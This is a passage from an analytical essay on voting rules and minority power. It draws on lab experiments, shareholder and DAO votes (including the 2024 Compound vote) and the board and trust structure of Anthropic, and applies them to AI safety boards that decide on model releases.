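These gains for the minority reduced the group's total winnings. In a group of four against two, moving 1% of the seats to the minority gives 4 points to each of two people and takes 4 from each of four, a net loss of 8. The observed shifts lowered total winnings by about 5% to 10% of the 1,600 points that a group would earn if the majority won everything. Voting costs probably changed little, since total turnout stayed about the same. The loss arises because the payoffs make every seat worth the same to everyone. A seat on a board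 could be worth more to a faction that would otherwise have no voice there.

The experimenters also made some of the hardest decisions for the voters by setting the best number of candidates for each side and dividing each voter's votes equally among them. The subjects only had to decide whether to vote. A real faction that spreads its votes over too many candidates can lose seats it should have won. In the example with seven seats, the faction with 210 votes could win nothing if it gave five candidates 42 votes each, because the other side could give seven candidates 70 each.

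Evidence from real elections is similar but harder to interpret. Casella and colleagues describe a study that found minority turnout about 5% higher in American localities with cumulative voting than in similar ones without it. Localities usually adopted the rule after a voting rights lawsuit, and the dispute itself could have made minority voters more active.

### Storable votes

Cumulative voting applies to elections for several seats. Storable votes work similarly for a series of yes-or-no decisions, letting members save votes for the proposals they care about most. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008) studied a version with two proposals in *Minorities and Storable Votes*. Each member must cast one regular vote on each proposal and can add two bonus votes wherever they like.

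In a committee of five where three members always oppose the other two, the majority has 12 votes to use across two proposals and the minority has 8. This example assumes that all members of a side care equally about a given proposal. In the equilibrium that the researchers tested, the majority casts 5 votes on the first proposal if it cares little about it and 7 if it cares a lot. The minority casts 2 or 6 on the same basis, and both sides save the rest for the second proposal. The minority therefore wins the first proposal by 6 to 5 when it cares a lot and the majority cares little. It wins the second by 6 to 5 if it cast 2 votes on the first and the majority cast 7. Each of these outcomes has a one in four chance, so the minority wins 25% of proposals, compared with none under simple majority rule.

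The experiment involved 167 students at the California Institute of Technology, the University of California, Los Angeles, and Princeton. Most sat in committees of five, split three against two, and one session used committees of nine, split five against four. A computer gave each member a value between 1 and 100 for winning each proposal. In some sessions it drew these values separately for each member, and in others everyone on the same side had the same value. Some groups could exchange messages, and in other sessions one person voted for a whole side. Members stayed on the same side, majority or minority, but joined new committees after every pair of proposals, for 15 to 30 rounds.

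| Values within each side | Committee | Proposals won by the minority | Minority's winnings per person, as a share of the majority's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 3 and 2 | About 15% | 16–20% |
| Separate | 5 and 4 | About 23% | 30% |
| Shared | 3 and 2 | 22–26% | 32–44% |

The researchers compared total winnings on a scale where 0 is the result of deciding by coin toss and 100 is the result of always choosing the option with the higher total value. With separate values, storable votes scored 10 points lower than simple majority rule, close to the predicted 9. With shared values, they scored 2 points higher, although the theory predicted a gain of 7. The minority's victories thus reduced total winnings modestly when its members had different priorities, and had little effect when they agreed about what mattered.

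Storable votes worked even though the students often departed from the best strategy. Most cast more votes on proposals they cared more about, which was enough to bring the results close to the predictions. Majority members often split their bonus votes evenly, a mistake that costs them little because they are sure to win at least one of the two proposals. With shared values, always splitting the votes evenly would cost a majority member about 8% of expected winnings and a minority member about 50%. Minority members made this mistake less often.

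The rule measures how much members care, not how much they know. If directors disagree because some want a faster release and others want more caution, it may be fair to let the side with more at stake win occasionally. But if they disagree about whether a model is dangerous, a director who is certain would save up votes just as readily when wrong as when right.

### A proposal to give losers more weight

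Another way to help a minority is to change the voting weights after each decision. In the theoretical paper *A weighted mechanism for minority voting in sequential voting*, Biard, Diss and Larabi (2026) propose such a rule for two unrelated decisions. Everyone has one vote in the first round. In the second, those who lost the first keep a full vote, while each winner's vote counts for α, a number between 0 and 1. Setting α = 1 gives simple majority rule, and α = 0 gives an earlier proposal in which only the losers vote in the second round.

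Suppose the first vote on a board of seven goes 4 to 3, and each member is equally likely to want a yes or a no in the second. If all seven vote again under simple majority rule, each has a 66% chance of getting the result they want. If only the three first-round losers vote, their chance rises to 75%, but the four winners' chance falls to 50%, so the average over all seven members falls to 61%.

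Biard and colleagues find that simple majority rule gives the highest total welfare when members care only about their own gains. For a committee of seven, they report that any α from about 0.76 to 1 does equally well. The reweighting has no effect in that range because, when α is above 0.75, the four first-round winners together outweigh the three losers, so any four members can still pass or defeat a proposal.

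The rule also gives members a reason to vote against a proposal they favour. Suppose six of the seven members favour the first proposal. Only four need to vote for it, so the other two can vote no, get the result they want and keep their full votes for the second round. The proposal passes by 4 to 3 instead of 6 to 1, and two of the three members with extra weight in the second round are people who favoured it. If three or more of the six vote no, the proposal fails.

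The authors then add harmony, their term for members' dislike of seeing others lose twice. This widens the range of α for which the rule does better than either extreme and can also make pretending less attractive. But the effect is erratic. In a committee of 51 with a minority of five, an α of 0.50 meets the model's condition for fully sincere voting only if members have a very strong taste for harmony, while an α of 0.55 meets it even if they have none. A committee could not choose α so precisely without knowing its members' preferences very well.

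### How a committed minority changes a convention

A minority can also win over the rest of a group, so that no vote is needed. *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola et al., 2018) studied this in online groups whose members met in pairs and earned money when both gave the same name to a picture. After a group had settled on a name, a committed minority consistently used a different one. The new name tended to take over once this minority reached about 25% of the group.

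A simple rule shows how a tipping point can arise. Suppose a committed minority always uses a new name, and everyone else uses whichever name at least three of their last five partners used. In a large group, a minority of 15% wins over a few people, but use of the new name stalls at about 20%. A minority of 25% wins over enough people at first to make others more likely to switch, and the new name spreads to almost everyone. The tipping point depends on the rule people follow, so there is no reason to expect it to be 25% everywhere.

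Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran a similar naming game with populations of language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Committed minorities could overturn conventions there too, but the share of the population they needed varied between models and could be different in newer ones.

Neither experiment tested a formal vote. Players in a naming game gain by matching their partners, whatever name they use, so they have no reason to resist a change once it is under way, while voters usually care which option wins. The game also has no final count to decide the result. In a majority vote, a united 75% always defeats a committed 25%. The experiments are more relevant to what happens before a vote, such as how a group of researchers comes to treat one safety test as standard.

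### From the laboratory to a board of seven

The jury experiments come closest to the work of a safety board, because the groups were about the size of a board and their members had different evidence about a question with a correct answer. Experts on a board could well make the same partial adjustment, approving a release despite their own doubts because the rule requires unanimity. Board members have an advantage over strangers, because they know which colleagues tend to be nervous and which have the relevant expertise, and they can ask for reasons.

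The turnout results apply less well to boards. In Osaka, voting could cost as much as a fifth of the prize, while a director who is already at the meeting can vote with almost no effort. Objecting, however, takes preparation and uses up goodwill. A director who is the only sceptic on a subcommittee might give up, much as the outnumbered students did, even if half the full board would agree. This is a guess, since the students had no colleagues to face and nothing to argue about.

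Storable votes would also work differently on a board whose members know one another, since most of the students could not coordinate and kept changing committees. Suppose a board splits 5 to 2 and uses the same rule, with two proposals and two bonus votes for each director. The majority has 20 votes and can put 10 on each proposal, while the minority can put at most 6 on either, so five directors who agree to split their votes evenly will win both. If the board splits 4 to 3, the majority can put 8 votes on each proposal and the minority can put 9 on one, so the minority can win a proposal even if the majority coordinates in the same way.

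The same directors also meet repeatedly, so they can trade favours and punish broken promises. This makes binding caucuses and deals between factions easier to sustain than among students who joined a new committee after every pair of votes. A permanent minority may still have little to trade, because a majority that already wins every vote doesn't need its support.

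## Recorded votes with absent or abstaining voters

The boards and committees that decide on AI models rarely publish their votes, so outsiders cannot count the absences or see who voted together. Listed companies publish the totals of shareholder votes, including abstentions, and organisations governed through digital tokens record every formal vote on a public ledger. Most of these votes concern pay, mergers and money, and the voters are owners rather than appointed experts. The totals still show how small a share of eligible voters can decide the outcome.

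### How much a large shareholder can control

*The Effect of Shareholding Dispersion on the Degree of Control* (Cubbin and Leech, 1983) defines the degree of control as the probability that the largest shareholder is on the winning side if every other shareholder votes yes or no independently and with equal probability. Penrose's formula approximates the same probability for members with one vote each.

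Suppose one shareholder owns 20% of a company and eighty others own 1% each. The large holder needs more than 30 of the eighty to agree. On average 40 do, and the number seldom falls as low as 30, so the large holder wins about 99% of votes if a tie counts as half a win. If four holders own 20% each instead of the eighty small ones, the first holder needs at least two of the four to agree. That happens in 11 of the 16 ways they can vote, so the first holder wins 69% of votes.

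The two holders own the same share of their companies, but the first has far more control. *Shareholder Voting Power and Corporate Governance* (Leech, 2001) gives the power index as 2α − 1, where α is the degree of control. This is the probability that the holder is decisive, which is about 97% in the first company and 37.5% in the second.

Leech calculated such figures for 444 large British companies without a majority shareholder, using share registers from 1985 and 1986 that listed every holding above 0.25%. Four of them show how much the second-largest holder matters. The last column shows Leech's power indices converted into degrees of control.

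| Company | Largest holding | Other holdings | Largest holder's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Life | 22% | Widely spread | Over 99.5% |
| Liberty | Over 22% | Another holder with over 22% | About 75% |
| Securicor | 31% | No other large owner | Over 99.5% |
| Bulgin | About 31% | Another holder with 22% | About 93% |

In *The Relationship Between Shareholding Concentration and Shareholder Voting Power in British Companies* (1988), Leech found that holdings between 20% and 30% gave voting control in many cases but not in many others, although researchers had often assumed that 20% of the shares was enough to control any company. Most holdings above 35% were almost as good as a majority. Voting power was more concentrated than ownership in every company studied.

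A few large shareholders acting together would have had even more power. In over 75% of the 444 companies, the six largest shareholders, voting as a bloc, would have decided at least 99.99% of votes. The six owned a majority of the shares in only 30% of those companies, and between 20% and 30% of the shares in about 8% of them.

Leech had records of who owned the shares but not of how they voted, so these are only blocs that could have formed. His results also assume that the other shareholders vote independently, but many investors follow the advice of a proxy adviser, a firm that recommends how shareholders should vote. If twenty of the eighty small holders in the first example follow the same adviser, they become a rival bloc of 20%, and the large holder's chance of winning falls from 99% to 75%, as at Liberty. If forty follow it, the adviser decides nearly every vote and the large holder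 wins about half the time.

Leech also assumed that everybody votes, which understates the power of large holders. In the example with eighty small holders, the 20% holder is certain to win if fewer than twenty of them vote.

### Tesla's vote on investing in xAI

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders voted on whether to ask the board to authorise an investment in xAI, the AI company founded by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. The proposal, led by shareholder Stephen Hawk, left the amount and form of the investment to the board.

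Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025) gives the totals from Tesla's regulatory filing.

| | Votes, in millions | Share if abstentions are left out | Share if abstentions count |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 1,060 | 54% | 43% |
| Against | 916 | 46% | 37% |
| Abstained | 473 | – | 19% |

Tesla's bylaws treat abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed although votes cast for it exceeded votes cast against it by more than 140 million. It fell about 165 million votes short and would have passed if 35% of the abstaining votes had been cast for it.

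The proposal drew more than twice as many abstentions as any other at the meeting. Glass Lewis (2025), a proxy adviser, listed the board's position as undetermined and recommended a vote against the proposal because it did not think shareholders should decide the matter. Shareholders who usually follow the board had no recommendation from it, which may explain why so many abstained. Some of them may have meant to stay neutral, but under the rule an abstention was not neutral.

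Opponents with 37% of the votes prevailed only with the help of abstentions, and the totals don't show that they acted together, so it would be wrong to call them a bloc that controlled the outcome. They also won very little, because the vote was advisory and the board could still invest. Tesla's general counsel told the meeting that more votes had been cast for the proposal than against it, and that the company was still considering what to do (Jacobs, 2025, *Tesla shareholders approve $1 trillion pay package for Elon Musk*).

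At the same meeting, about 75% of the votes supported Musk's pay package. Musk owned roughly 15% of the company, and Outlook Business' *Tesla Shareholders Approve Elon Musk’s Record $1 Tn Pay Package* reports that Texas law allowed him to vote those shares for his own pay. The package would have passed without his votes. If turnout was around 70%, about two thirds of the other votes supported it. A large shareholder's record of wins therefore doesn't by itself show that the shareholder is in control.

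### Majorities that fell short of two thirds

Tesla's directors serve three-year terms, and only some of them face election in any year. In 2024, shareholders passed proposals to shorten the terms to one year and to let a simple majority decide more questions. CTV News' *Tesla shareholders approve CEO Musk's US$56 billion pay, company's move to Texas* reports that the board had opposed both. In November 2025, a proposal to elect every director annually won again, by 1.328 billion votes to 1.119 billion, or 54% to 46%.

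Tesla directors' terms stayed at three years. In a letter of November 2026, Tesla explained that changing its governing documents requires the support of two thirds of all outstanding shares, not just of the votes cast (UA.News, *Tesla shareholders vote on re-election of chair Denholm*). A proposal with 54% support would miss that threshold even if every shareholder voted. Electrek (2025) reports that earlier proposals to abolish Tesla's supermajority rules had also won majorities but never enough votes to pass. In December 2026, the shareholders re-elected Musk and two other directors for another three years.

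Tesla's turnout makes this threshold very hard to meet. Teslarati's *Investor's Corner* quotes an investor who put turnout at 70.5% in the 2024 vote on moving Tesla's legal home to Texas, and an analyst who put the previous record at 63%. At 70.5% turnout, a change to the governing documents needs about 95% of the votes cast, so holders of 4% of all shares can block it. At 63%, the change fails even if nobody votes against it.

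By October 2026, Musk owned 19.8% of the shares. If he votes against a change or stays away, it passes only if holders of 83% of all the other shares vote for it. In practice, he can block a change alone unless the other shareholders are united enough to overrule him.

The same arithmetic would apply to a merger between Tesla and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which the companies were negotiating in December 2026. An investment manager quoted in *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026) says the merger would need the votes of half of all outstanding shares. Tesla's many small investors often don't vote their shares.

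A new voting programme could change what happens to those shares. Mint's *Tesla sets December vote on Elon Musk’s CEO role* reports that small investors will be able to leave standing instructions to vote with the board at future meetings. They can choose whether to include mergers and contested elections, and can override the instructions at any time. If investors include mergers and then do nothing, their shares will be voted as the board recommends instead of counting against the merger. The programme would raise turnout, but all the additional votes would follow the board's recommendation, so these investors would vote as a bloc without having discussed the question.

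### Turnout among token holders

Turnout is far lower in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote on how to run a piece of financial software and spend its funds. Members vote with tokens, which are tradable digital units that usually carry one vote each. The software that counts the votes can often carry out the decision too.

Falk, Pathan and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Governance*, collected every formal vote up to December 2022 in four large DAOs. Aave and Compound run lending services, Uniswap runs an exchange, and Lido helps people earn a return by pledging cryptocurrency to secure a network.

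| DAO | Votes studied | Average number of voters | Average share of all tokens cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aave | 130 | 122 | 3.2% |
| Uniswap | 29 | 773 | 4.6% |
| Lido | 149 | 6.5 | 5.6% |
| Compound | 141 | 72 | 7.7% |

In almost every vote, the three or four largest voters together had at least half of the votes cast. Uniswap had more than a hundred times as many voters as Lido, but the extra voters did little to spread power. In Aave, half of the votes cast equaled only 1.6% of all tokens.

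More recent studies measure participation in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare. *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025) counts members instead of tokens and finds that in the median DAO only 4.16% of members had ever voted or made a proposal. Smaller DAOs generally had higher participation. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an average participation rate of about 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% in traditional corporations.

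*Democracy for DAOs* (2025) found much higher participation in DAOs on the Internet Computer network, averaging about 64% of voting power. Turnout is therefore not always low when tokens carry votes. But this figure covers only tokens that their owners had locked up for voting, so it leaves out many of the owners least likely to vote.

Many token holders cannot vote because they have not registered their tokens. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 large DAOs using data from September 2025. In 36 of them, holders must register their tokens to vote, and on average they had registered only 21% of the tokens in circulation. One reason is that many people keep their tokens with exchanges or lending services, which often cannot register them or face pressure not to. In 39 of the 48 DAOs,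 the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power.

Delegation is meant to let inactive holders give their votes to someone who follows the issues. Pahari and colleagues found that it often concentrated power further, because most DAOs don't let holders split their votes among delegates.

When a faction delegates its votes, they can split even if one firm owns them all, because delegates do not always vote as the owner would. Falk and colleagues describe a proposal to extend Uniswap to another blockchain. The venture capital firm a16z, a large investor, voted against it and lost. Some of the delegates who opposed a16z were voting with tokens it had delegated to them.

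### The Compound vote of July 2024

In July 2024, a group with less than 7% of Compound's tokens won a vote to take control of tokens worth about $24 million. A large token holder known only as Humpy led the group, which called itself the Golden Boys. Proposal 289 would have placed 499,000 of Compound's COMP tokens for one year in an investment scheme the group had designed. The group had failed twice before, in May and earlier in July, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Compound DAO passes $24 million proposal in alleged governance attack*.

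Voting on a $24 million Compound Finance proposal began late on a Thursday and ran through the weekend. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*. Only 57 addresses voted, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*, and one person can control several addresses.

Compound has 10 million tokens, so 13.2% of them were used in the vote, and 6.8% were cast for the winning side. Compound's quorum was 4% of all tokens during the period Falk and colleagues studied. If it was also 4% in 2024, the winners could have met the quorum by themselves.

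The supporters also had to be very united. If holders of 3.6% of their votes had switched sides, the vote would have been tied. That much unity would be hard to reach among hundreds of small holders, but it is easy when a few people control most of the votes, because fewer people have to agree.

Critics accused the group of buying large numbers of tokens on the open market to win the vote. The winning side's tokens were worth about $33 million at the price implied by the reports, roughly $48 a token. Falk and colleagues had estimated that swaying most votes in the four DAOs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and took this as a sign of safety. Their figures came from earlier years, when prices were different. The purchase price also overstates the cost of such an attack, because the buyer can sell the tokens afterwards.

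The 499,000 tokens could have been worth more as votes than as money, because a faction that wins narrowly once could use them to win later votes comfortably. The group had won with 682,191 votes, and the extra tokens would have given it nearly twice as many votes as its opponents had just cast. Unchained reports estimates that the transfer would have given Humpy enough COMP to influence later votes.

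The group gave up the transfer within days. Compound's delegates had quickly drafted two defensive proposals, including one to delay the execution of decisions. The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* reports that, after intense discussions, the group agreed to cancel its proposal in exchange for a planned new product that would benefit COMP holders, including Humpy. The opponents had lost the vote but could still obstruct its result, and the group's own tokens were likely to lose value if other investors lost confidence in Compound.

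Some DAOs guard against sudden purchases of voting power by requiring voters to lock up their tokens, often for years. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs, ten of which relied on buying votes, and say that none of the DAOs in their own sample that require locking had suffered such an attack. But many holders dislike tying up their money, so they hand their tokens to intermediaries, which lock the tokens and keep the votes. The locking requirement thus helped single intermediaries gain lasting majorities in two DAOs, with 53% of the voting power in Curve and 65% in Balancer.

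### Observed shares and the turnout formula

Under the turnout formula, a bloc is certain to win when its share reaches t/(1 + t), where t is turnout among the other members. At the average turnouts Falk and colleagues recorded, a new bloc would need 3.1% of the tokens in Aave, 4.4% in Uniswap, 5.3% in Lido and 7.1% in Compound. It would need 39% at the 64% turnout in the Internet Computer DAOs, and 41% at Tesla's turnout of 70.5%.

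In the Compound vote, holders voted with 6.8% of the tokens outside the winning side. At that turnout, the formula gives a critical share of 6.4%, and the winners had 6.8%. A real group won with about the share that the observed turnout required. This isn't evidence for the formula, which only restates that the larger side wins.

The share is much higher when calculated from registered tokens only. About 19% of all COMP tokens were registered to vote in September 2025. If the figure was similar in July 2024, around two thirds of registered tokens were voted, and about 36% of registered tokens went to the winning side. On that assumption, turnout among registered voters was close to shareholder turnout at a large company. Most of the tokens that weren't voted belonged to people who had never registered.

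The success of a planned attack also depends on whether turnout stays the same when opponents notice the threat, as the formula assumes. At Compound, analysts had warned of an attack, but opponents cast only about 634,000 votes, fewer than the 770,000 cast in total in an average vote up to 2022. Pahari and colleagues recount that another DAO, Indexed Finance, nearly lost its funds because of low participation, but a prominent member raised the alarm and many people voted against the attackers at the last minute. A faction that relies on absent opponents therefore has a reason to keep its plans quiet and the voting period short.

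The formula gives the share a holder needs to win when all opponents vote together. The 22% holder at Sun Life was far below that share, but would still have won more than 99.5% of the time if the other shareholders had voted independently.

### Owners and appointed experts

A group can buy more votes at Tesla or Compound, but the members of a company's safety committee are appointed. An outsider who wants to control such a committee has to influence the appointments or persuade the members. Most shareholders and token holders can also sell if they dislike a decision, which gives them less reason to study it or stay to fight it. A committee member who resigns in protest loses their vote, and their replacement may be more compliant.

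The voters in a DAO also change from one proposal to the next. *Mapping Partisan Fault Lines Within DAOs* (2026) had to leave out addresses that voted on fewer than 40% of recent proposals to find lasting factions in the Nouns DAO. A committee keeps the same few members, so a surprise like the one at Compound would be harder to arrange.

Turnout of 5% is implausible on a board, because attending is part of a director's job. Abstentions are a more likely problem, since a director may have a conflict of interest or feel unable to judge the evidence. Scaled down to a board of nine, Tesla's vote on xAI would be roughly four for, three against and two abstentions. Under a rule like Tesla's, four directors who wanted to release a model would lose to three who opposed it.

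## Who holds the votes at AI companies

Power at an AI company depends largely on who appoints its directors, because an investor cannot outvote appointed directors just by buying shares. At Anthropic, which became publicly traded on 19 November 2026, four founders can win any ordinary shareholder vote, and three trustees may be enough to choose most of the board. At OpenAI, a majority of a foundation's directors can replace every director of the company.

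The table shows the size of the smallest group that can control each decision at Anthropic if every body decides by a simple majority of all its members.

| Decision | Who votes | Fewest who can control it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing new trustees | Five serving trustees | 3 |
| Electing four of the seven directors | Five trustees | 3 |
| Electing the other three directors | Seven founders and the other shareholders | 4 founders |
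| Decisions of the board | Seven directors | 4 |

### Four founders and one share

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which Financial Express describes from the company's revised prospectus.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders personally | One per share, together 49.9% on general shareholder matters |
| F | Founder LLC, a company formed by the seven co-founders | One share with 50.1% on general shareholder matters |
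| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | One share, which elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, with some legal exceptions |

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If four founders want one board candidate and three want another, the three lose by 50.1% to 49.9% even if they and every outside investor vote their Class A shares against the four. Buying more Class A shares therefore never lets an outside shareholder decide the result.

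The founders' personal shares matter when a proposal needs more than a simple majority. Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу* reports that the seven founders would keep about 22% of the Class A shares after selling some in the public offering. Class A shares carry 49.9% of all votes, so the founders' portion would carry about 11%, bringing their total to about 61% if they vote together. To reach two thirds of all votes, they would need only about 14% of the votes held by others.

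The founders' votes at Anthropic do not depend on how much of the company they own, as they would with ordinary shares, and new share issues cannot dilute them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. A founder who sells too many shares can still lose their place in Founder LLC. The Straits Times lists resignation, death and removal for "cause" as the other ways to lose it.

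The special votes start to expire only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. Until then, each departure changes how many of them are needed to direct the Class F share.

| Members of Founder LLC | Votes that make a majority | Members who can prevent a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

If only three members remained, two of them could direct 50.1% of the votes in a company that investors expected to be worth $1.5 trillion. An even number of members could tie, and the outcome would then depend on the rule for ties. If that rule left the Class F share unvoted, the Class A shareholders would decide the matter. None of this is imminent, since all seven founders are still at the company five years after they started it.

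Once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic will divide its directors into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Only one group will face election each year, as at Tesla. If the groups have two, two and three directors, shareholders who could vote on all seven seats would need two annual elections to replace a majority. If the trust still chose four of the directors, shareholders could never replace a majority.

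Investors also lost their own board seat when Anthropic went public. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board on 7 October included Dario and Daniela Amodei, elected by holders of common shares, and Yasmin Razavi, elected by investors with preferred shares. Anthropic had created the investors' seat in 2023 to give them a direct voice on the board. Under the new structure, Class A and Class F shareholders elect all three directors together, so the same four founders can decide every one of these seats.

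### How many trustees choose the board?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to make Anthropic balance profit against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. The trust agreement determines how many trustees must agree on a director, but it was not public when loops wrote. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

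Three of the five trustees can choose a majority of Anthropic's board if decisions need a simple majority of all trustees. If the agreement requires four votes, two trustees can block any change and keep the sitting directors in place. If three trustees make a quorum and decisions need only a majority of those present, two trustees can choose four directors. The share of trustees needed to choose a majority of the board could therefore be anywhere from two fifths to all of them.

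Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company's board chose the first trustees in 2023 after a year of searching and interviewing. Since then, the serving trustees have chosen new ones. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by three of the lawyers who designed the trust, says the trustees must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. The people the trustees oversee can therefore give their views on new trustees but cannot vote on them.

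Trustees serve one-year terms. The lawyers present this as a way for colleagues to re-evaluate one another often. Short terms could also help a narrow majority take over the trust. If three trustees can decide alone, they can decline to renew the other two and appoint people who share the majority's views. A trust divided 3 to 2 could then become unanimous within a year.

The trust's membership has changed a good deal. Neil "Buddy" Shah, one of the first five trustees, was still the chair in October 2026. Other trustees then included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported another appointment that month.

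### An empty seat and a casting vote

The trust can elect four directors, but it has less control over the board if its trustees leave a seat empty. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected, left the board in May 2026, and loops found that the trustees had still not replaced him as of 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders.

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, let the chief executive break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. With one of the board's seven seats vacant, Dario Amodei could therefore win a vote with the support of only two of the other five directors. If directors voted by coin toss, his vote would decide the outcome in 20 of the 32 ways the others could vote, or 62.5%. Any other director's vote would decide it 25% of the time. On a full board, the figure would be 31% for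 every director, so the vacancy doubled the chief executive's formal voting power.

The same problem could arise by design if one account of the prospectus is right. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trustees elect only three directors outright. They nominate a fourth but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which HeadTopics expects the founders to control. This is weak evidence because the site compiled its account partly with AI from a CTV News report. Financial Express and NDTV Profit describe the trust's power over a majority of directors without mentioning a consent requirement.

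Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of its board. Controlled companies don't need a fully independent nominating committee, and The Standard reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

If the committee's consent is necessary, the committee could keep the seventh seat empty by rejecting every nominee. The trustees would then have three of the six directors, and if the old rule on ties still applied, the chief executive would have the casting vote. The committee could also stop the trustees from removing the seventh director, in which case three trustees would control three seats instead of four.

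Even when the trustees have elected all four of their directors, they have only a bare majority on the seven-seat board, and those directors are free to disagree with them. If each of the four independently sided with the trustees 90% of the time (a cohesion of 0.9), the trustees' position would defeat three united opponents only 66% of the time, but it would win 94% of the time if the other three voted at random.

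### Changing the trust

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained the right to elect most of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this third route a failsafe and said the required supermajority would grow over time.

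AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that the 2024 certificate let stockholders change the trust if they met certain voting thresholds, which they could do in either of two ways. The votes attached to the trust's own share did not count.

| Route | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by class | A majority of the founders' voting common shares, of the Series A preferred shares, and of the other voting preferred shares | 75%, 50% and 75% of the same classes |
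| One combined vote | 75% of all votes | 85% of all votes |

Both routes also needed the support of 75% of the directors. On a board of seven, that means six votes, so any two directors could block a change. The trustees could therefore protect the trust if only two of their four directors stayed loyal, although they would need all four to win an ordinary vote against the other three.

Two founders could probably block the first route as well. In September 2026, each of the seven owned between 241 and 245 million shares. If their voting common shares were divided as evenly, five founders would hold about 71% of them, short of the 75% threshold. The founders would have an even stronger veto in a combined vote with the current share classes. Four of them could withhold the 50.1% attached to the Class F share, while all seven together would still need outside support to reach 85%.

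These thresholds may no longer apply. The certificate that loops examined after an amendment in September 2026 contained no way for other shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other share classes. Loops concluded that any failsafe must be in the unpublished trust agreement. The final certificate for the public offering could differ from the one loops read.

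Some of the 2023 terms have lasted. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee, Anthropic said that existing trustees still chose new ones in consultation with the company. The trust's share of the board has grown from one of five seats to four of seven, slightly less than the three of five originally promised. The Standard reports that Anthropic has also planned for the trust's special share to disappear, in which case the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit rules.

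Critics were most suspicious of a term that lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough, enforce the trust agreement. AI Lab Watch thought this might be an easy way to subvert the trust, a worry that *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had raised earlier. A more ordinary explanation is that the trust serves a purpose instead of particular beneficiaries, so no beneficiary could go to court if the trustees broke its terms, and someone else must be able to. But the enforcers named in 2023 were the company and its investors, not members of the public whom a dangerous model might harm.

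### From the trustees to a model

Even if all five trustees believe a model is too dangerous to release, they cannot order Anthropic to hold it back or dismiss the chief executive. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* (2023), an Anthropic spokesperson said the trust would have no power to remove any employee, even after it had chosen most of the board. NDTV Profit reports that the 2026 prospectus contains the same limit.

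The trustees would have to persuade their four directors to hold a board vote before Friday. If any of the four refused, the trustees could remove that director and elect a replacement, but the replacement would need to understand the evidence and vote in time. Meanwhile, the model would be released by default. The threat of removal could still make directors listen, especially if the trustees raised their concerns weeks in advance.

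The trustees also need to know when there is a problem. Morley and colleagues say the trustees can ask for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but the company can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential information. The trust must also get advance notice of certain actions. Loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The 2024 certificate required five days' notice for a sale of shares with at least half the votes. Loops does not list releasing a model to customers, which is different from transferring it.

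Bilanz goes further and says the trust can block important decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' 2023 account, which describes rights to elect directors and receive notice but no general veto. The undisclosed terms might include a veto, or the claim might refer only to the trust's power to block decisions through the directors it elects.

In 2023, Anthropic expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" about very powerful AI and did not expect the trust to take part in everyday decisions. Stokel-Walker found that the 2026 prospectus did not make clear who has the final say on a release. The trustees therefore have considerable power to appoint directors, but they can affect a particular release only through directors who choose to consider it.

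The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Loops lists both among the directors the trust elected, although this is an inference in Liddell's case. With two members, a simple majority requires both to agree, so either can keep the default in place.

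### OpenAI's Foundation

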